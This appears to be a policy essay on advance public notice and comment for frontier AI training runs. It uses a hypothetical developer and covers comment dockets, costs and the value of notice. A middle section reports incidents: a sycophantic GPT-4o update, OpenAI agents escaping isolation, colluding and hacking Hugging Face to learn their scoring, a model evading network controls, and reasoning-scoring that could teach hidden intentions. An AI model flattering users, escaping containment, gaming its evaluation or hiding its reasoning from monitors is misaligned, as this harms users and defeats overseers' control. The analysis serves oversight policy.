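*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of comments, with 42.3 million that 44 agencies received between 2016 and 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 30.6 million of them. Marcum and Paine (2026) say in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that dockets rarely receive 100,000 comments or more, and point out that the APA doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments. In the *DOCKET* data, half of the provisions that received any comments received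 only one or two.

Spangher and colleagues found that 63% of industry's points were mainly about costs and 67% of law firms' were mainly about legal authority, while labour unions wrote most often about safety. Individuals covered a wide range of subjects. About 30% of all comments were technical, as were nearly 10% of the comments from individuals.

It is harder to tell whether comments change rules. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that businesses had more influence where they supplied a larger share of the comments.

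In a later study, Spangher and colleagues found that when an agency modified a provision, it adopted wording from about 11% of the comments on that provision and paraphrased another 12%. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. These figures leave out provisions that stayed the same. Where both versions of a rule were available, agencies kept about half of the proposed provisions unchanged, dropped 43% and modified only 8%.

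Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, tracked requirements through 36 EPA rulemakings. The agency revised 69.0% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. But the difference within any one rulemaking was too uncertain to rely on, so the agency may revise controversial rules more. Most revisions were to requirements that nobody had commented on. Fan and Yao also cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no matching change to the rule. Love thinks agencies often cite comments to protect a decision in court, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*.

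Connections also help commenters influence agencies. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) argue that groups have exceptional success when they employ former agency officials as lobbyists. In other work discussed by the Niskanen Center, Dwidar found that agencies respond more to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. The virologist would therefore be wise to get a hospital association or a group of vaccine researchers to sign her comment.

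On this evidence, a duty to answer comments would sometimes improve a training plan, but it would probably favour organisations with money and lawyers. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* goes further, claiming that court enforcement always causes significant delay and a bias towards regulated firms. Other scholars dispute the delay, but the claim is still a reason to be careful about letting anyone who dislikes Alder's answers challenge them in court.

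### The docket that was mostly fake

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and received more than 22 million comments. Nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. The New York Office of the Attorney General spent years investigating the comments, using bank records and internal emails, and published the results in *Fake Comments*.

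There were fake comments on both sides. Broadband companies paid for a secret campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. One college student in California submitted about 7.7 million in support of the existing rules, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew their contractors were committing fraud. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

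Even the published number of comments can be wrong. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file on regulations.gov, the government's main comment site, could say how many people it represented, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that their test of this raised one docket's count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grants when the real figure was about 164,000.

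A docket on Alder's run should therefore not display a running total, because journalists would treat it as a vote. Officials also don't need to verify every commenter's name, since an argument about the length of a biology test is just as good if it's anonymous. Identity matters when a comment relies on who wrote it, such as when someone claims to have worked on Alder's security team.

### Comments written and sorted by AI

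Schneier (2021) observed that investigators caught the fake net-neutrality comments because they were crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing ones in huge numbers. This has since happened at least once. In June 2025 Southern California's air-pollution board rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving tens of thousands of emails. The Los Angeles Times found that an AI-powered platform had generated more than 20,000 of the comments against the plan (*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments*, 2026). Nobody can be sure whether the comments swayed the board.

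AI-generated comments aren't a problem everywhere yet. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, which the institute had an AI write, reports that a detection program flagged very few comments in two FCC dockets. One of the dockets had only 61 comments, so it wasn't an obvious target for a campaign. Some agencies are considering systems to screen out AI-generated comments, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

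Screening out all AI-assisted comments would be a mistake, because AI also helps real people take part. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, had people draft comments with and without a language model. The model made writing much easier for people at every level of education, but it didn't help them understand the policy. Officials might receive more well-written comments from people who misunderstood the proposal.

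Spangher and colleagues had several models comment on 558 sets of proposed rules without telling them what to argue, then compared the results with real comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched one that a person had made. One model, GPT-5 mini, opposed what an agency proposed in 5% of its points, compared with 30% for people. Procedure was the subject of 60% of its points, compared with 16% for people, and it hardly ever argued from experience. An unmatched point could still be a good one, and the newest model in the test, GPT-5, is now more than a year old. But if officials want an AI's opinion of Alder's plan, they can ask several models themselves. They need the public for things a model can't know, such as what happened at a laboratory that tried something similar.

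At least seven federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. AI is useful for grouping form letters, but it could file a virologist's comment under "general concerns about data" with 4,000 complaints about copyright. A person should read at least one comment from every group and every comment that doesn't fit a group. Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn decisions made with the help of AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). A House bill, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), is meant to help agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments without discouraging mass comments.

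### What specialists told the Commerce Department

The comments on the 2024 reporting rule are probably the best sample of specialists' views on advance notice. They concern the design of the rule, since there was no particular training run to discuss.

In MIRI (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worries about AI escaping human control, supported quarterly reports but pointed out that a company could start a risky run just after filing one. If a company unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold, MIRI wanted it to tell the government promptly, for example within a business week. Under that rule, Alder could not have decided on a run in late April and said nothing until 15 July. MIRI also suggested making the time between reports proportional to the length of a typical large run, and sorting the information into three levels of secrecy.

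Some of its questions were practical, such as how each computing cluster could be shut down in an emergency. It cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the electricity took three hours.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, focused on whether officials could trust the reports they received. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) asked for the raw results of safety tests, including odd results that companies might discard as one-offs. A single success at planning a biological attack could matter more than a reassuring average. Chaudhry also wanted anonymous profiles of the testers, listing their expertise and any financial ties to the company, and a confidential channel for employees who thought a report was misleading. To help officials find unreported runs, he proposed a national register of large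 collections of AI chips.

Encode Justice, a youth organisation, found a flaw in the definition of a biological model. The department planned to apply a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* gives the example of two models, one with 60% biological data and one with 40%. If the second uses twice as much data overall, it trains on more biological data than the first but is not subject to the lower threshold.

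Alder's run is a good illustration. Its 80 billion genome tokens would take

6 × 10¹² × 8 × 10¹⁰ = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

This is nearly five times the biological threshold, but genomes are only 0.2% of the data, so nobody would call the model primarily biological. Alder would have to report the run anyway because of its total size, but the department's planned separate survey for biological models would not have covered it. Encode suggested a clear percentage or a fixed quantity of biological data, and the fixed quantity would work better for Alder.

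Industry was mainly concerned about the workload. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. It said the department's estimate of an average of 333 hours a year per company was far too low. It also wanted a guarantee that nobody could obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) made similar points and preferred annual reports. If a rule covers only the next six months, a company that reports each January could plan, start and finish a run between August and December before reporting it.

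CCIA's objection to unclear wording was stronger. The draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which is broad enough to include trivial updates. CCIA asked for a list of exempt activities. It also proposed open consultation on the questionnaire. Under the draft, the public could comment on the rule but not on the detailed questions, which were arguably more important.

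Specialists from different organisations often found the same problem. MIRI, Chaudhry and Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, all wanted surprises reported faster, within about a week. This overlap suggests that a fairly small number of good comments would have covered the main faults. The department never finished the rule, so there is no way to tell which suggestions it would have accepted.

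### Who should comment on Alder's plan

The most useful commenters on a training run are people who know something Alder doesn't. Biologists could explain which viruses are most dangerous to include, and engineers who have trained large models might recognise an unstable design. The outside biosecurity group could say whether two weeks is long enough, though it might hesitate to criticise a client. Alder's own staff may know the most, which is why Chaudhry's confidential channel is attractive. Rivals also have the expertise, but they have a reason to slow Alder down.

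Members of the public without special knowledge may still have strong and reasonable views, for example about whether AI should lead AI research at all. A docket measures those views poorly because commenters are self-selected. A properly sampled survey would measure them better, and lawmakers could consider the results when they set general rules.

Experience with AI policy suggests that specialists would comment. Tran and colleagues studied 40 federal dockets related to AI, including requests for information. Comments from universities cited about eight times as much research as comments of the same length from businesses, and civil-society groups also cited more than businesses did. But citations are an imperfect measure of knowledge, since a company engineer may have first-hand experience that no paper covers. The study also left out most comments shorter than two pages, and the virologist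 could make her point about the genomes in a paragraph.

Would a small vetted panel find more than an open docket? Developers haven't opened frontier training plans to either, so direct evidence is lacking, but some invented numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose Alder's plan has one serious fault. A panel of ten experts reads the whole confidential file, and each has a 20% chance of spotting the fault. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

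1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

An outsider who reads only the public summary might have a 0.5% chance of finding the fault. If 500 outsiders read it carefully, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. If only 50 do, the chance falls to 22%. The first few notices would attract plenty of readers, but the thirtieth might not.

The panel's 89% is also too high if its members have similar backgrounds, because they will tend to miss the same things. In the ice-minus case, a committee without an ecologist barely considered the spread of the bacteria, and the public notice drew no comment that might have corrected the oversight.

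For most runs, a panel would probably find more than an open docket would, mainly because the panel could see the list of viruses, the scoring rules and the security plan. An open docket would still be useful as a check on the choice of panel members, especially for runs with unusual data or safeguards. It should include specific questions, such as "Is 14 days enough to test this model's biological abilities?" The Commerce Department also asked specific questions in 2024. The panel could read the comments and publish a short list of the significant ones for Alder to answer before 1 June.

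Alder could then remove the human viruses and go ahead, because that change would follow naturally from the discussion. But it should have to take comments before adding hacking tasks that the notice had ruled out.

Some of the best comments would be unsafe to publish. To explain why a particular virus shouldn't be in the dataset, the virologist might have to describe what somebody could do with it. Under the Federal Register notice for the Commerce Department's docket, commenters with confidential business information could send one version for officials and another for the public, along with a reason for the secrecy. A docket on training runs could use the same arrangement for dangerous information. The virologist would send her full argument to the panel, and the public would see only that she objected to some of the viruses and had given the panel her reasons.

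## What a notice would catch and what it would miss

The virologist can object to Alder's genomes because they appear in the plan. Much of what has gone wrong at AI companies since 2025 would not have appeared in even an honest plan. Sometimes the company had made a bad choice before training. In other cases a mistake or bad habit arose during training, or nobody could see the problem until there was a finished model to test.

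### Faults a reader could have found in the plan

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and started restoring the old version on Monday.

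The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

A notice could have included both facts, one under rewards and the other under testing, and many researchers could have spotted the problem. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had shown two years earlier that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A reader who saw a new reward based on user ratings and no test for flattery would have had reason to ask whether the model would learn to flatter users. They couldn't have known how bad the result would be, because each change had looked beneficial by itself and the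 harm depended on how much weight each reward got.

A notice might still have changed nothing. Before the release, some of OpenAI's own expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial liked it. Comments from outsiders who had never used the model would have been easier to ignore.

The update would probably not have required a new notice under the rule suggested for Alder either, since that rule covers further training only if it adds more than a quarter to the reported computing power. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch every minor update. It would be better to require a short public entry whenever a company adds a new kind of reward to a model that millions of people use.

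The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a more complicated failure. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. The agents found ways to exchange messages, got online, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own network. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test would score them.

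An informed reader could have found several worrying things in the plan for these tests. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The news site CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying the model was "trained to be highly persistent", and its training also covered collaboration between agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task.

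OpenAI also ran the tests without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, the company found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and tools could make it over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

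A commenter who designs tests for agents might well have asked what a very persistent model would do with an impossible task, and who would be watching. But the notice would have needed to cover evaluations as well as training. Alder's specimen notice has this gap, since it includes a promise to pause if the monitors fail for 24 hours but doesn't specify whether they run during tests. A rule that covered only models meant for release would not have applied to the research model.

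Outside testers can leave gaps in their plans too. The UK's AI Security Institute gave agents open internet access for a hacking exercise, and one of OpenAI's models took two unauthorised actions. OpenAI reports that the testers hadn't explicitly told the agents what internet use was allowed, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause. Another reviewer might have noticed that omission in the instructions.

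### Faults that began during training

The first signs of the Hugging Face incident had appeared two months earlier. The training run began on 7 May, according to an OpenAI talk cited by Willison (2026), a software developer who has followed the case. On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour.

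On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

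OpenAI could not have listed these events in a notice, but it could have said how it would respond if they happened. Alder promises to pause if its model reaches any outside network. If OpenAI had made and kept the same promise, it would have paused in late May, about six weeks before the break-in.

Whether it would have kept the promise is less clear. The managers who handled an outage in early July didn't know how significant the agents' messages were, although colleagues had seen some of them weeks before. A stopping condition is useless if the employee who sees the trigger doesn't recognise it or can't reach anyone with the power to stop the run.

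Training had also made the model's behavior worse. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that agents had become more likely to probe their surroundings during one training run, and that the scoring system had sometimes rewarded them for it. A developer can promise in advance to look for trends like that, but it can't know which ones it will find. Public knowledge of what happened in May and June also depends almost entirely on OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days at the company, and their agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training.

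Another OpenAI research model got online on 20 September, despite the changes the company had made since July. OpenAI had configured the training system to give the model a stored copy of the web, as Alder says it will do. The model found a gap in the network controls and used it to contact an outside chatbot. Most people reading a notice of the run would have been reassured by OpenAI's written safety argument, which "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", in a passage quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

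The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and plans to train a replacement for this model from scratch.

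A reader could reasonably have asked when the company last tested its shutdown system, and a notice could include that date in one line. But reading a notice wouldn't have revealed the gap in the network, because somebody had to attack the system to find it. OpenAI has since had its strongest models attack the system, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists new routes to the internet among the models' findings.

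Anthropic made a simpler mistake. It accidentally gave models internet access during a phase of testing when they weren't supposed to have it, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. A notice would have been wrong because it would have described the intended setup.

The same is true when a company accidentally trains on a model's written reasoning. If the scoring program has access to the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but leaves out its real intentions. That would make the monitors OpenAI wishes it had been running in July ineffective. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designs its training to reduce this danger.

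Anthropic also tries to avoid scoring a model's reasoning during training. But when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had given scoring code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error had also affected the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a notice, Anthropic would have truthfully written under "objectives and rewards" that it didn't intend to score the reasoning. An engineer or auditor with access to the training records could have found the error, but a member of the public reading the notice could not.

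### What only the finished model revealed

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at hacking, and gave selected organisations access so they could fix their software first. The company said it hadn't trained the model specifically to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A notice would have listed coding among the training tasks, but so would a notice for almost any frontier model, and no reader could have inferred a sudden jump in hacking ability from it.

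The line on expected capability would have helped only if Anthropic had predicted the jump. Otherwise the best protection was to apply the stricter safeguards from the start, as Alder does for biology.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the government was "apparently caught by surprise" and had to improvise with legal powers not designed for AI.

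The dispute was about a vulnerability, and people still disagree about how serious it was. Testers could have looked for it only once they had the model and its safeguards, so no plan would have revealed it. But if a notice had been filed before training, officials would have known months ahead that a powerful new model was coming, and they could have booked testers and agreed on a procedure.

This benefit is limited, because officials already knew from the Mythos announcement in April what such models could do, and the White House had ordered a voluntary testing programme. Bullock proposes a law that would give the government suitable powers and the company a fair process. Without such a law, officials might still have used export controls even if they had known about Fable since the winter.

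Ordinary use can also reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few staff a model that works on long tasks. The company saw new kinds of failure that its tests hadn't captured, paused access and built better tests before letting people use the model again. The most useful entry in a notice for this model would have been the one on planned internal use, because a small first group limits the damage from surprises.

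Outsiders sometimes find the problem first. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers worked from traces on a public website, and a training plan would not have shown them what to search for.

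The table sorts the main cases by where the fault was first visible. The Hugging Face incident has two rows because the weak test plan and the agents' behaviour were separate faults.

| Event | When someone could first have known | Most relevant line of a notice | Who could have noticed | Visible in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | When OpenAI chose the rewards and tests | Objectives and rewards; testers | Researchers who study flattery | The plan, in part |
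| Hugging Face: tests without monitors | Before the July tests | Monitoring | Specialists in testing agents | The plan |
| Hugging Face: agents' messages and internet use | May 2026 | Conditions for stopping | OpenAI's staff and monitors | Training |
| Scoring the model's reasoning | When the faulty code first ran | Objectives and rewards, which would have been wrong | Engineers and auditors | Training |
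| September internet access | When someone attacked the controls | Network access, which would have been wrong | Security testers | Training |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | When Anthropic tested the trained model | Expected capability | Anthropic's testers | The finished model |
| Fable 5 export controls | When testers had the model and its safeguards | Dates; expected capability | Outside testers and officials | The finished model |

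This small sample could overstate or understate the value of notice. The revealing line of a plan is easy to pick out once you know what went wrong, so the top two rows probably make notice look more useful than it would be. The table also leaves out any fault that a colleague spotted in a plan and the company fixed, because no incident followed.

Nearly all of the cases began in post-training or testing, so a notice filed before pre-training would have come too early to describe the relevant choices. This strengthens the argument for a second filing before reinforcement learning. OpenAI now accepts part of that argument. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, says companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It also admits that these documents can't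 yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

### What developers can forecast

Developers can forecast the loss closely, as Marin did for its Delphi models, but specific abilities are much harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from the loss of smaller models. Performance followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

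Some of the difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose a hacking task takes 50 steps, the model must get every step right, and it succeeds at each with probability p. Its chance of finishing is p⁵⁰:

| Success at each step | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 97% | 22% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

A developer that predicts 98% when the true figure is 99% could therefore expect a model that fails most such tasks and get one that completes most of them. The formula is too simple because real agents can notice and correct mistakes, but it shows how a small, steady improvement can look like a jump.

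Forecasts that combine many tests do better, because errors on different tests partly cancel out. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rate, a five-point gain takes about four months, but this one came less than three months after Astra's release. A forecast based on the trend would therefore have been too low, but by a fairly modest amount.

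Epoch found a larger gap from the trend when it looked at hacking alone. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, which is longer than Alder's whole run. Epoch was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws.

People who forecast further ahead have made larger errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

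An official reading Alder's notice should therefore trust the loss forecast, treat the general capability forecast as uncertain by several months of progress, and assume that the model could be much better than predicted at any single dangerous skill. None of these methods is much help in predicting behaviour, and OpenAI could not have used a scaling law to predict that its agents would start a message board.

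### How withheld details changed METR's view

Even an expert may misjudge a company's safeguards from a public summary. In 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument with access to material that Anthropic left out of the public version.

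METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

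Some of the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader of the published report could have viewed the monitoring more favourably than METR did. The overall verdict was still low risk, but the reason for it changed. If safety depends on a model's limited ability, a more capable successor needs a new argument.

This is one review of one company, and it covered models that already existed. It is still good evidence for giving vetted readers the complete file, especially on monitoring, where the public version of Alder's notice would list only the subjects and frequency of its tests. It also suggests that vetted readers should be able to tell the public when the summary gives too favorable an impression, even if they can't explain why.

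### A rough estimate of the value

The benefit of finding faults early depends on a chain of events. For one kind of fault in one run,

value = F × N × R × A × H

F is the chance that the plan or set-up contains the fault. N is the chance that the notice shows the fault, R is the chance that a reader recognises it, and A is the chance that the developer acts on the warning, each given that the earlier steps have happened. H is the harm avoided by acting.

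Here are illustrative numbers for two kinds of fault: hazardous data, like Alder's genomes, and a hidden gap in network controls, like the one in September. Both are assumed to do $1 billion of harm so that they are easy to compare.

| Factor | Hazardous data | Hidden network gap |
|---|---|---|
| F: the fault exists | 5% | 20% |
| N: the notice shows it | 90% | 2% |
| R: a reader recognises it | 60% | 50% |
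| A: the developer acts | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of avoiding the harm | 0.81% | 0.18% |
| Value per run, if H is $1 billion | $8.1 million | $1.8 million |

The numbers are guesses, but F should not be tiny. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, although most presumably caused much less than a billion dollars in harm.

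If 30 runs a year each had these chances of both faults, notice would prevent roughly one such harm every three years.

Doubling any of the probabilities doubles the value, so the one that matters most to a designer is the one with the most room to rise. For hazardous data, that is A, the chance that Alder acts. The notice already shows the data, and readers can't do much better than 60%, but raising A from 30% to 90% would triple the value to $24.3 million. For the network gap, Alder would readily close the hole once it knew about it, so raising A would add little. The limiting factor is N, the chance of exposing the gap. Attack tests by outsiders might raise N from 2% to 40%, which would bring the value to $36 million, though most of that value would then come from the tests.

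For the faults that notice is best at showing, what matters most is whether the developer responds. The record is discouraging. OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o, a team saw agents misbehaving in late May, and a security tool raised an alert in June. Each time, somebody inside the company had noticed something, but the work continued. Companies may respond to many other warnings that never make the news, so 30% could be too low. Still, requiring a written answer, or a short wait while officials consider a serious objection, would do more than only letting more people see the plan.

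H is the least certain number. Notice would be worth $81,000 a run for hazardous data if the harm were $10 million, and $810 million if it were $100 billion. People who agree on every probability in the table may still disagree about advance notice because they differ on how bad an AI accident could be.

The formula also leaves out preparation, which can be valuable even when nobody finds a fault, as it might have been with Fable 5.

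## What notice and waiting would cost

By the rough estimate above, notice would be worth about $10 million a run if each of the two faults did $1 billion of harm. In return, Alder has to prepare the filing and officials have to read it. The run may also start late, and Alder may find it harder to change its plans. The paperwork and review are cheap, and their cost is fairly easy to estimate. Delay could cost nothing or hundreds of millions of dollars, depending mostly on when Alder files.

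### Filling in the form

In the Federal Register notice for its 2024 draft rule, the Commerce Department estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on their reports, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. At an assumed $200 an hour, each company would pay about $67,000 a year. Alder's run costs about $650 million at the current chip price used below, so a year of reports would add about 0.01 per cent to that cost.

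CCIA may be right that this was far too low. The draft gave companies 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to answer follow-up questions. After reporting a large run, a company also had to report again in each of the next seven quarters, even if it had nothing to add. If only five companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend 1,000. But even at twenty times the department's figure, Alder would pay $1.3 million, or 0.2% of the cost of the run.

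Belfield expects documentation to cost a small fraction of the run's cost. A public notice would cost more than a confidential one because Alder would also have to write answers to the comments it received. If writing the summary and answering the significant comments took 2,000 hours at $200 an hour, the work would cost $400,000.

### Reading the notices

The number of officials needed depends on how many notices arrive. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that pace, a company would release about 30 models a year. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, counts roughly five frontier labs. If all five matched Google's pace, they would release about 150 models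 a year.

Many of those releases wouldn't involve a new large run, since companies often build several models on one base. If one in five did, an office would receive 30 notices a year. That estimate is probably a bit high, because Google's autumn was unusually busy.

Suppose two officials spend a week on each confidential notice. Thirty notices a year would take 60 working weeks, which is less than two full-time jobs. A public notice needs more work, because somebody has to check what the company withheld, run the expert panel and read the comments. If that takes five people four weeks, 30 notices would keep about 14 people busy all year. Notices won't arrive evenly, though, and four in the same month would need 20 people.

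The Institute for Progress estimates that the full cost of a technical employee at the US government's AI testing centre is about $350,000 a year. Twenty reviewers would cost $7 million a year. Congress could recover that with a fee of about $230,000 per notice, which would be a very small expense for Alder.

The centre, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, couldn't easily find the money itself. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. IFP puts the centre's 2026 budget at $15 million because it counts half of a two-year government loan. IFP thinks the centre needs $26 million a year for a basic version of the work the administration has assigned to it, and $84 million for all of it.

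The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Khan says the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act implied about $100 million a year, but thinks the harder problem will be hiring scarce experts whom companies can pay more. If so, $350,000 per reviewer may be too low.

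Europe is only slightly better staffed. The unit that enforces the AI Act's rules on frontier models had 36 people when its new powers began in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office was then adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Two months later, its AI safety unit still had only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), so many of the new staff had either not arrived or gone to other teams. Reviewing 30 public notices a year would occupy a third to a half of that unit's staff.

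### A hundred thousand chips with nothing to do

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed so far, Alder's 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, and 30 idle days would cost $144 million.

Two dollars an hour is now too low. Nvidia's H100 is about as fast as the chips assumed for Alder, and in mid-October the average price in completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, Alder's cluster would cost $6.6 million a day, or $197 million for 30 idle days. At the advertised price, those 30 days would cost $254 million, though a customer renting 100,000 chips would surely negotiate.

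These prices may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the weeks that followed.

More importantly, a 30-day wait need not produce 30 idle days. The cost is

chips × 24 × hourly price × idle days × (1 − r)

where r is the share of the rent that Alder recovers by using the chips for something else. The idle days are whatever remains of the waiting period on the day Alder would otherwise have started. If the rental begins on 1 June, the results at $2.74 are:

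| When Alder files | What the chips do meanwhile | Idle days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Nothing to wait for | 0 | $0 |
| 15 May | Other work worth 70% of the rent | 13 | $26 million |
| 15 May | Nothing | 13 | $85 million |
| 1 June | Nothing | 30 | $197 million |

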